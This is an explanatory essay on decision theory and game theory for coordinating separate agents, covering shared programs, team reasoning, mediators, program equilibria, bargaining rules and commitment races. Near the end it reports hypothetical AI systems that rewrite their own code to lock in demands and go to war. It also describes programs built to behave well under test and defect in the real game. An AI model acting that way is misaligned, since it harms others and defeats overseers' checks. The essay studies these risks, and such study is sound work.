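Such reasoning can also lead people to hold back. A commenter from New Zealand decided not to vote for a small party that had failed to enter parliament at the previous election, because they expected it to do somewhat worse this time. They guessed that over 30% of the party's potential voters reasoned the same way. The party received about half as many votes as before. This fits the commenter's explanation, but it would also fit if supporters had lost interest, and the commenter doubted that the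 number of people reasoning this way had grown.

Another commenter thought people vote out of loyalty and social feeling, and that the argument about similar voters is a rationalisation. This objection counts more against the explanation that voters reason similarly than against the explanation that they share a norm, because a norm can coordinate people who never think about why they follow it. However, a norm that people follow out of habit is much simpler than R, which estimates how many hosts it has and adjusts its policy to match.

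### Burning $1,000 for a distant predictor

A thread in *Canaletto's Shortform* tests the idea on a two-party case. Late in the history of the universe, a civilisation is splitting into regions that can no longer affect one another. You learn that Omega lives in a region that split off before you were born. Omega will donate $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and $1,000 if you don't. You want charities to have more money. A sceptical commenter asked whether you should burn the $1,000, and what the contract would be.

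If you trust the description, burning your $1,000 brings charity $1 million, while donating it yourself brings a total of $2,000. Burning is better even if you trust the description only slightly. Suppose Omega is as described with probability p, and otherwise donates nothing. Burning the money is then worth an expected 1,000,000p dollars to charity, and donating it is worth 1,000 + 1,000p. Burning is better if p is above 1/999, or about 0.1%.

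A defender of contracts replied that the contract here is the fact that Omega has made this offer and that you know about it. This contract calls for you to burn the money and, because it includes what you know, for Omega to donate $1 million. You should let it influence you before you see what it calls for. The defender admitted that calling the fact a contract adds little in this case, and that the idea is more useful when the contract is an agent that must examine a situation and decide what to do. But the example was meant to show that a contract can be much simpler than the agents it coordinates, so that they don't need to simulate one another in detail.

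The example leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because only Omega has to predict anything, as the sceptic acknowledged when introducing the example. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes a related distinction. If a distant agent will check whether you did your part before it does its own, you can reason normally about the effects of your action. If it acts only on a guess about you, you might get the benefit without doing anything, unless its guess somehow depends on what you actually do.

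The example also assumes that you know which distant agent you are dealing with. Other commenters on the same essay object that any proposed partner could have countless rivals that want something different. Suppose a rival would donate $1 million only if you kept your money and $1,000 if you burned it, and that it exists with probability r. Burning is then better only if p − r is above 1/999. Without evidence about which kind of agent is more common, the huge reward gives you no reason to burn anything.

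### Whether the verdict depends on who runs the program

A contract might be more useful if a large agent that nobody can understand built a small, understandable agent and gave it some of its power. The sceptic anticipated this idea but doubted that it would help, because the small agent would be "downstream" of the large one. Deciding whether to accept the small agent's proposals would be as hard as dealing with the large agent directly.

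The defender answered that a program's result doesn't depend on who runs it or why. 23 + 17 is 40 whoever adds it, even if they get it wrong. A large agent's motives determine whether the program influences it, but not what the program prescribes. Soares has a similar example with two calculators. You check whether 7 divides 1331 and use the answer to make a bet. Later, someone else checks whether 1331 is prime, which includes dividing it by 7. That step gives the same result as your calculation, but it would be odd to say that it caused your bet.

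The arithmetic supports part of the proposal. P can run R to learn what R prescribes for Q without knowing Q's motives, and Q can't change that prescription by wanting a different one. In the ten-agent example, each host can work out that R prescribes contributing for the other hosts.

Correct computation doesn't guarantee the other parts of the proposal. If Q can foresee the results of several programs, it can offer the one that favours it, and that program can still run correctly. This is why the proposal tells agents to commit before they know the verdict, but checking the program's arithmetic can't show whether Q did. Q can also give R false information. In Dai's game, if player 2 tells R that it is player 1, R correctly prescribes A to both players and they lose.

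A correct result also doesn't guarantee obedience. A shopkeeper and a customer can agree that 23 + 17 is 40, and the customer can still leave without paying. The sceptic worried about this step from agreeing on a result to acting on it.

### Opaque hosts

The sceptic asked how you could know that a "giant messy agent" would follow the contract instead of laughing at you for wasting resources on it. Agents that interact repeatedly can inspect the contract or small delegate that the other has sent and stop cooperating if something is wrong, but agents that cannot affect each other have no chance to make such checks.

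The defender had two answers. First, the contract, not its hosts, must find out who follows it. It has to do this without using facts that only one host knows, since otherwise its instances might reach different conclusions. Second, the contract needs to reason about a whole class of possible hosts rather than any particular one. The number of hosts might matter, but not whether a specific agent is among them.

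The ten-agent example supports the second answer, because R's choice depends only on whether s is above 1/6. But R still needs an estimate of s, and it contains only what the ten agents have in common. If all ten are opaque, each may lack evidence about s, so moving the question from the agents to the program doesn't answer it.

Another comment in the *Canaletto's Shortform* thread suggests a way to get some evidence about an agent that is too large to understand now, since it may once have been small. If you can see that the small agent committed itself to an agreement, you can do your part while it is still growing. It does its part once it is large enough to see what you did. Each side can then check on the other, although at different times. The comment also notes that an agent may make very bad commitments while it is small, and suggests that it should make few commitments at that stage.

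### Agents that are not already cooperative

A commenter replying to Ngo's proposal about following a third party's advice doubted that Nesov's idea could solve coordination problems in general. The commenter thought it might at most help agents start cooperating if they are "already sufficiently nice". The reply was that contracts describe what coordination looks like once agents have established it and have nothing to do with niceness, and that the main open question is how agents should establish coordination.

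In the ten-agent example, suppose R will prescribe contributing and an agent is deciding whether to host it. The agent loses 0.6 by hosting R if its decision has no connection with anyone else's, so R gives a selfish agent in that position no reason to accept it.

The answer changes if R can detect which agents host it and its policy depends on how many do. Suppose R prescribes contributing only when there are at least three hosts. With exactly three, each gets 0.2, and if one leaves, the other two stop contributing and everyone gets nothing. All three therefore have reason to stay. But a fourth agent gets 1.2 by remaining outside and only 0.6 by joining, so the group stays at three. A stricter program could prescribe contributing only if all ten agents host it. If the other nine host it, each agent gets 3 by hosting it and nothing by refusing, so even a selfish agent has reason to host it.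 This is an *assurance contract*, which takes effect only if enough people sign. It is fragile because a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing. Ten agents that can't communicate may also have no way of counting the hosts.

Similarity can help when they can't count. Let s₁ be the probability that each of the other agents hosts R if this one does, and s₀ the probability if this one doesn't. Assuming that R prescribes contributing in either case, hosting it is better by

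3.6(s₁ − s₀) − 0.6,

which is positive when s₁ − s₀ is above 1/6. An evidential agent that believes this should host R, but a causal agent should not. The shared program therefore doesn't entirely replace cooperation by similarity. It does reduce how similar the agents have to be, because only their decisions about hosting R need to be correlated, and R can then coordinate many later actions.

### The missing model

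After several replies, the sceptic still found the idea too abstract and said that a general theory should grow out of particular cases that it clearly resolves. The ten-agent example only partly meets this demand, because it assumes that R exists, that some agents host it and that the hosts obey. A formal model would have to derive these things from what the agents believe and want. The comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* that recommends choosing contracts by one's values calls it "strangely difficult" to fit the pursuit of particular goals into the process of establishing coordination.

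A model would also have to handle many programs at once. One forum comment replaces the single policy of UDT with many contracts of limited scope, each binding only the agents that accept it. In its example, an agent that knows the 100th digit of pi is odd would normally ignore an imaginary agent that knows the digit is even. But an agent that hasn't calculated the digit has to take both possibilities seriously. To coordinate with this ignorant agent, the first may have to accept a contract that also gives weight to the imaginary agent.

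Contracts with overlapping scopes can give conflicting instructions, and a host then has to decide how much influence each should have. The defender in the $1,000 exchange compares this to a language model, in which many small circuits influence the next word. But a language model learns how much influence each circuit should have from its errors on training data, and an agent that deals once with strangers it will never observe has no such errors to learn from.

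## How separate agents come to follow one policy

In the ten-agent example, the shared program worked because its hosts obeyed it. Game theorists have several formal models that derive separate players' obedience to a common source from what the players want and can observe.

### Players who share an aim

Alice and Bob's button game, with its prizes of $200 and $100, is a version of what game theorists call Hi-Lo. *Team Reasoning*, a paper on the theory and the evidence for it, lists three Nash equilibria for Hi-Lo: both players choose the better option, both choose the worse one, or each chooses the better option with probability 1/3. Randomising this way would win Alice and Bob only about $67 each on average.

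Ordinary best-response reasoning can't single out button 2. As *Testing team reasoning* explains, a player who asks "What should I do?" gets a conditional answer, because each button is best if the other player presses it too. The answer is definite if the player asks "What should we do?" instead.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the main theories of this second way of thinking, called *team reasoning*. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Bacharach's definition, in which a person team reasons if she works out the best feasible combination of actions for her team, "then does her part in it". UDT 1.1 treats the instances of one agent much like the members of a team.

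Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, describe two changes in a person who reasons like this. She aims at the group's payoff, and she reasons differently from her aims to her decisions. Only the second change helps Alice and Bob, because they already want the same thing. If Alice started caring about their total winnings, all three equilibria would remain.

Each player has to believe that the other also thinks of them as a team, but they don't need a device or a message, or to see each other's choices. On Sugden's account, a team exists to the extent that its members believe they belong to it, which includes having beliefs about how the others reason. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, therefore argue only that choosing the best combination can be rational for an agent that identifies with the group.

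Nearly everyone in the few experiments on Hi-Lo chooses the better option, but this is weak evidence for team reasoning. A player who expects her partner to press a button at random would also press button 2, since it is worth $100 on average and button 1 is worth $50. A stag hunt separates the two explanations better. If half a stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, a team reasoner goes for the stag, but a hunter who expects her partner to choose at random takes the hare, because going for the stag is worth only 2 on average.

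Team reasoning can also recommend cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the team's aim. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the aim is to maximize the two players' total payoff, a team reasoner should cooperate even with someone who is sure to defect, because this raises the total from 2 to 5. If the aim is to maximize only the payoff of people who identify with the team, suppose the other player is a team reasoner with probability w and everyone else defects. Each team reasoner then expects 3w if all team reasoners cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so cooperating is better only if w is above 1/3. Theories of team reasoning differ on what a team should aim at, just as a shared program could count the benefits to everyone or only to its hosts.

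### A private signal

Players with different aims can sometimes coordinate by obeying a random signal. Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called *correlated equilibrium*, in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or dare. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The device picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both swerve, only the first driver swerves, or only the second does.

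A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to swerve, so daring gets 7 and swerving gets 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, so swerving gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring gets (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. If they tossed a coin in public to decide who dares, each would average 4.5. If each simply swerved with probability 2/3, which is an equilibrium without any device, they would average about 4.67.

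The drivers need to know how the device works, and each must see their own instruction but not the other's. If the device tells both to swerve and one driver finds out, that driver will dare and get 7. But they don't necessarily need a trusted third party. An essay from Equilibria Club describes how two players could use cryptography to compute a random action for each so that neither can infer the other's.

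The driver obeys the signal because it is evidence about what the other driver will do, just as the walker packs her umbrella after hearing the forecast. Obeying it is therefore not deference. Aumann (1987) showed in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that a correlated equilibrium also results when players share a prior and each does what is best given their own information.

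No signal can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever a player learns about the other's choice, the player gets a higher payoff by defecting, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. To cooperate, the players need a way to make one player's action depend on what the other has agreed to do.

### A mediator

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a *mediator*, a reliable party that acts for the players who ask it to. It can't force anyone to use it, and players who don't delegate choose their own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player then has three options, with these payoffs:

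| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If the other player delegates, delegating yields 3 and anything else yields at most 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating does exactly as well as defecting. A player therefore never loses by delegating. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since neither player gains by being the only one to delegate.

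*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) presents the general definition of a mediator, which lets players send it messages. For every possible group of senders, the mediator has a rule that turns their messages into actions, which may be random. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that any equilibrium in which everyone uses a mediator can also be reached with a minimal one, where the only message players can send is that they are joining. They also proved that in symmetric games, some mediator makes the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium.

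The mediator in the table needs to know only who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* analyzes the same arrangement with slightly different payoffs and shows that it is unusually stable, because no group can make all its members better off by deviating together, whatever the other players do. The paper also shows that the prisoner's dilemma is, in a sense, the only game where a mediator with so little information can achieve this. In other games, the mediator may need to see every player's action before it moves, as it could if it ran on a router that carried all their messages.

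A mediator that only tries to benefit its members can discourage agents from joining. In the ten-agent project, an agent would still gain by staying out while the mediator contributed on behalf of the others. Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a mediator alongside the agents it served. When they trained it only to maximise total payoffs, some agents similarly refused to commit, either because they could exploit those who did or because the mediator's aims didn't match theirs. They dealt with this by adding constraints that made commitment worthwhile for each agent. The mediator could also achieve more when each commitment lasted several steps.

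Language models can now design such arrangements. *CoopEval* (2026) has them propose mediators and contracts for four social dilemmas, then checks whether each proposal makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium or meets the stricter test that a player never does worse by cooperating, whatever the others do.

Delegating is deference if the player accepts the mediator before knowing what it will do. It differs from a host obeying a shared program because the mediator carries out the action itself, so the player has no later chance to change their mind.

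### Programs that read each other

The players can do without a mediator if each hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

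Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player could do better by submitting a different program, so the two programs form a *program equilibrium*.

Tennenholtz proved that this trick works for any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives every player at least its *threat point*. A player's threat point is the most it can guarantee itself when all the others try to hold its payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 1. To produce such a combination as a program equilibrium, the players all submit the same program text, which assigns a part to each player by number and punishes anyone whose program differs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) recounts that similar results were already known for games that patient players repeat. In those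 games the punishment comes in later rounds, whereas a program that reads its opponent's program can punish a departure even when the game has only one round.

Program equilibrium is so general that it doesn't settle which policy the players should share when they disagree. For example, the shared text could have player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate only half the time. Player 1 would then get 1.5 on average and player 2 would get 4. Since both are above 1, neither could gain by submitting something else.

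The players also need an agreed programming language, a computer that runs both programs, and access to the full source code. Even then, cooperation that depends on identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A player could list several acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all beforehand.

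### Cooperation by proof

A program can instead check what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof, in a standard theory of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the theory proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

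It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each is looking for a proof about the other, who is looking for a proof about the first. The argument that they cooperate, which Vladimir Slepnev found, goes as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.
2. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
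3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
4. The theory of arithmetic can itself prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

Löb's theorem forced the first program in Payor's tiling example to reject its own copy, but here it helps the programs cooperate, because a proof that they cooperate makes them do so. No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because a FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation.

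The two FairBots don't have to be copies of each other. They can be written in different languages and, within limits, even search for proofs in different formal systems. P and Q needed roughly this when each built a program to work with the other's.

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 3 when it could safely get 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second check, and cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets 5. The second check requires a stronger theory, which adds the assumption that the original theory is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails, and no such search would fail if the original theory were inconsistent.

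A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. The 2016 paper on bounded agents proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so the agents still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* studies games in which a player's payoff falls the longer its program runs.

Small differences between bounded programs can greatly change the outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. In the paper's proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns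 each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs used above, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets nothing.

They also found match-ups they couldn't settle. DupocBot may face a program that will cooperate with it only because that program's own search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove this failure within the same length limit, and whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open question in logic. DupocBot could therefore defect against a program that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this matters little for reliability because Lean checks each proof regardless of who wrote it.

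### Cooperation by simulation

Running the opponent's program is simpler than proving something about it, but two programs that each begin by simulating the other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and makes the same move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating, and all the others copy it. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against Oesterheld's program, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the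 opponent's last move. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that play those games once.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that in a three-player game, each program would have to simulate two others, and so would start 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. At ε = 0.05, this is 1.9, so the tenth generation would have about 613 simulations.

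Practical attempts suggest that simulating an opponent's program is more reliable than analysing it. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysis proved so unreliable in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a successor tournament supplied a safe way to simulate opponents. Language models may make analysis more practical, since they can read code that wasn't written to be easy to analyse. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces code with strategies written in prose, which a language model interprets. However, the model's interpretation is not a proof, so it doesn't carry FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

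### Seeing only part of the other program

Most agents can't read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues therefore consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible programs. They prove that this partial information is useless if it reveals nothing about relevant behaviour. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player chooses, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect.

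A player might test the other's program on a few sample inputs before the game, but the other player can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. The tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real game. Similarly, knowing that an agent contains a shared program R doesn't help if the agent can ignore R without anyone noticing.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including DupocBot and unconditional cooperators and defectors. In each population, programs with above-average payoffs became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every sampled population came to cooperate, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Cooperation generally declined when programs could read less of each other, with some exceptions when they could read very little. The results depend on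 which programs are available at the start. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

### Contact, code and enforcement between branches

Branches of one agent already have much of what separate players must arrange. They run the same code, so they don't need to exchange it or agree on a language. They also have a common ancestor whose ordering of policies can break ties, as in Dai's game.

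But they can't exchange messages or punish each other. Their ancestor could have left both of them the same random number or handed control to a machine that would act in either branch, but only if it had thought to do so before the toss.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega helps the agent's instances coordinate by reading the agent's policy, much as one program reads another. But the agent hasn't delegated its choice to a program, so the instance that sees heads can still refuse to pay.

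If the two branches are separate players who each care only about the money in their own branch, the heads instance can avoid any loss by refusing to pay. Correlated equilibria, mediators and program equilibria all give each player at least what it could guarantee by itself, so the heads instance won't pay under any of them.

If both instances care about the money in both branches, weighted by the prior, they are a team, and paying is their best combination of actions. They need no signal, mediator, readable code or enforcement. But team reasoning gives an instance a reason to pay only if it identifies with the team, and the heads instance would have to identify with a team whose other member it knows will never exist.

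## Choosing a common policy when aims and beliefs differ

The heads instance may not want to identify with a team, but it can still work out what the team should do. Branches of one agent inherit the same prior and utility function from their common ancestor, so each policy has a single expected value for all of them. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value.

Separate agents may share neither aims nor beliefs. Suppose P and Q want money for the same charity and must choose a policy for meeting Omega before it tosses its coin. P thinks the coin is fair and calculates that the policy of paying has an expected value of $45. Q thinks the coin has a 95% chance of landing heads and calculates −$4.50 for the same policy. If P and Q also support different charities, they must agree on how to combine their beliefs and their aims before they can rank the policies on a single scale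 and defer to the best one.

### An adviser both respect

Ngo suggests an agreement of the form "if you follow the advice of person Z then I will too". Z should be someone both agents regard as moral, neutral and competent. For two followers of the same religion, Ngo proposes that Z be its central figure, such as Jesus, Buddha or Muhammad. Followers of different religions could adopt whatever compromise their central figures would have reached.

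Agents that can't talk need an obvious common policy to defer to. Suppose two agents can each follow one of five excellent but obscure advisers, or a famous but less suitable one. Each agent gets 10 if both follow the same excellent adviser, 6 if both follow the famous one, and nothing if they follow different advisers. If each picks an excellent adviser at random, they match one time in five and average 2, so they do better by both following the famous one.

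This arrangement depends on both agents having the same picture of Z, because each follows its own prediction of what Z would recommend. Two followers of one religion can sincerely disagree about what its founder would advise, and they are then in effect following different advisers. The compromise between two founders is even harder to predict, because the founders would have to negotiate despite their different aims, which is what P and Q were trying to avoid.

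### Not knowing who one is

In Ngo's other way of finding Z, each agent forgets information until it no longer knows whether it is P or Q. Political philosophers call this position a *veil of ignorance*. An agent behind the veil chooses a policy for both, knowing it will turn out to be one of them.

If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, she should choose the policy with the highest average utility. If she is very cautious, she might choose the one that is best for whoever does worse. Suppose there are two policies:

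| | P's utility | Q's utility | Average | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 40 |
| Second policy | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 42 |
| First policy, Q's scale doubled | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 80 |
| Second policy, Q's scale doubled | 6 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 84 |

Doubling all of Q's utilities changes none of Q's choices, but it reverses which policy each rule favours. The average favours the first policy on the original scale and the second after doubling, while the cautious rule does the opposite. Choosing behind the veil therefore requires an exchange rate between P's utility and Q's, which neither agent's preferences provide.

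It also assumes that forgetting will lead the agents to the same prior. P and Q could each forget who they are and still disagree about Omega's coin. Soto doubts that advanced agents will all adopt roughly the same veil of ignorance.

### Scoring joint policies

One forum comment suggests extending updateless choice to several agents by ranking joint policies, which specify what every agent will do. The ranking would use a rule from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision.

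Nash bargaining is one such rule, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) describes its steps. Each agent first finds the best outcome it could get alone, its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). It then lists the outcomes it could get by working with its partner, discards any worse than its BATNA, and calculates how much it would gain from each of the rest. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains.

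If both BATNAs are 0, the second policy in the table has the larger product on either scale, so P and Q don't need an exchange rate. But they do need to agree on the BATNAs. If P could get 5 alone, P's gains would be 5 and 1 instead of 10 and 6. On Q's original scale, the products would then be 5 × 4 = 20 for the first policy and 1 × 7 = 7 for the second, so they would choose the first. P can therefore gain by convincing Q that P has good alternatives. A BATNA can also include harm that one agent would do to the other if talks broke down.

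Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies Nash bargaining inside a single agent that is unsure of its own prior or values. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them like bargaining partners. Their fallback if bargaining fails (the BATNA) is what the agent would get by updating in the ordinary way. The agent picks the policy with the largest product of gains over this fallback across the hypotheses.

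As *Geometric UDT* acknowledges, this works badly when two hypotheses have opposite utilities. A policy that gains d under one loses d under the other, so only policies with d = 0 leave neither worse off. The product is then 0 however much the policy gains under a third hypothesis, and the agent is indifferent between a policy that helps the third without hurting the other two and one that helps none of them. Two separate agents with opposed aims would block a third in the same way.

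A scoring rule presupposes that the agents have already agreed on how to resolve conflicts of interest. If they choose different rules, each can follow its own rule faithfully and still end up with nothing.

### Two rules that each award 60

Suppose P and Q must divide 100 sacks of grain. Each states a demand, and if the demands add up to more than 100, neither gets anything. P did 60% of the work and thinks shares should reflect work. Q has to feed 60% of the people who depend on the harvest and thinks shares should reflect need. Each has bound itself to its own rule, so each demands 60 and both get nothing. If both had followed the same rule, whichever it was, one would have received 60 sacks and the other 40.

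*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a similar failure between AI systems. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between such systems.) Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both can lock in their demands before discovering that the demands clash.

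Deference contributes to the failure here. Once Q has bound itself, an instance of P that chose its best response would accept 40, but P gets nothing because it keeps to its earlier resolution.

To see why P would bind itself at all, suppose that two agents who both wait end up splitting the grain equally, and that an agent who waits gives in to one who has bound itself. P's payoff comes first:

| | Q waits | Q binds itself |
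|---|---|---|
| P waits | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| P binds itself | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Let c be the probability that Q binds itself. Binding is worth 60(1 − c) to P and waiting is worth 50(1 − c) + 40c, so binding is better if c is below 1/5. If each thinks the other is 10% likely to bind itself, each expects 54 from binding and 49 from waiting, so both bind themselves and get nothing.

### Commitment races

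This is a simple version of a commitment race, in which each party tries to bind itself first so that the others have to give way (Kokotajlo 2019, *The "Commitment Races" problem*). Kokotajlo focuses mainly on agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even when someone made the threat only because they expected the agent to give in. It also threatens others when it expects them to give in.

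P gives way if it learns of Q's commitment before making its own, whether by watching Q or by reasoning about it. The first agent to commit therefore doesn't necessarily win. Thinking a little longer can make P lose, so P has a reason to commit before thinking carefully. *The Commitment Races problem* describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. An agent that sees the advantage of becoming updateless may do so too early, when its prior is still poor.

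In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

These two rules can divide the grain very differently. Suppose P can use all 100 sacks but Q has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 sacks, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of its maximum, about 67 sacks for P and 33 for Q. If P has adopted the second rule and Q the first, their demands add up to about 117 sacks, more than the 100 available.

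One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the war and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit before they have done the necessary thinking. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each can gain by committing a little earlier than the rest.

Another objection is that people seldom carry out threats that would also hurt themselves. But few people can bind themselves for life on a whim, while a program could do so by altering its own code. Reputation may also restrain powerful AI systems less than it restrains people. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless after first learning of the concept, and later being glad that the resolution wasn't binding. *The Commitment Races problem* presents the danger as a serious possibility but not the default outcome.

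The incentive to race depends on whom an agent expects to meet. In the grain example, P should wait if it thinks Q is more than 20% likely to hold firm. A population with enough stubborn agents therefore discourages others from making early demands, provided those others know about the stubborn agents before they commit.

### Whether symmetry avoids the race

Ngo argues that UDT leads to commitment races because it treats each party as making its own commitments, earlier and earlier in its thinking. He thinks the problem goes away if the parties focus on symmetric commitments, which they all make together. In the grain example, this leaves only the outcomes in which P and Q do the same thing, so neither can gain by committing first. They can both wait and get 50, or both bind themselves and get nothing, so they wait.

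A reply to Ngo objects that this assumes there is no race. That holds if all agents make only symmetric commitments, but agents can also race over whether to accept that limit. If Q binds itself to 60 instead, and P would then accept 40, Q gains 10 by refusing symmetry.

P could limit its offer to partners that also accept symmetry, and it could reject anyone else's demands. But Q might already have committed itself by the time it learns of this condition, and then both would get nothing.

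Even agents that accept symmetry can disagree about what it requires. Dividing by work, dividing by need and dividing equally all treat P and Q alike, because under each rule the two would swap shares if they swapped circumstances. P and Q can therefore each demand 60 while accepting symmetry in good faith.

### What more capable agents would do

Soto argues that updateless agents may coordinate worse with one another than agents that respond to what they learn. He sees a trade-off within one agent between using a fact and coordinating with instances for which that fact is different. This trade-off takes another form in bargaining. If agent P lets its demand depend on agent Q's, it can avoid a clash, but it also gives Q a way to influence its demand. If P ignores Q's demand, it is betting on its prior beliefs about Q.

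In the grain example, two updateless agents that each start with c at 10% get nothing, while two agents that wait get 50 each. An updateless agent gets 60 against an agent that responds, but does badly against another updateless agent whose prior recommends a different division. Soto knows of no convincing argument that advanced agents will converge on compatible priors or on one idea of fairness.

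Yudkowsky expects capable agents to avoid commitment races, which he thinks occur only between agents that respond foolishly when someone claims to have committed first. He had similar doubts about the claim that two perfectly rational agents that knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and those doubts led him to develop an earlier decision theory.

Yudkowsky illustrates a better response with a game in which one player demands part of $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If he thinks $5 is fair and someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by making it, however early they commit. Yudkowsky also loses money by responding this way, because he gets about $4 × 5/6 = $3.33 on average instead of the $4 he would get by giving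 in. He is deferring to this policy if he follows it because he adopted it beforehand.

A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* cited a policy of this kind as a solution to the problem. DiGiovanni answered that a demand may be pointless against this policy and still seem worthwhile to someone who doesn't yet know that the other player follows it. Suppose you agree to a demand for $6 only 80% of the time, so that the demand is worth $4.80 on average. A stranger who thinks there is a probability s that you always give in expects 6s + 4.8(1 − s) dollars from the demand, which is more than $5 if s is above 1/6. The stranger may therefore commit to the demand, and one time in five you will both get nothing.

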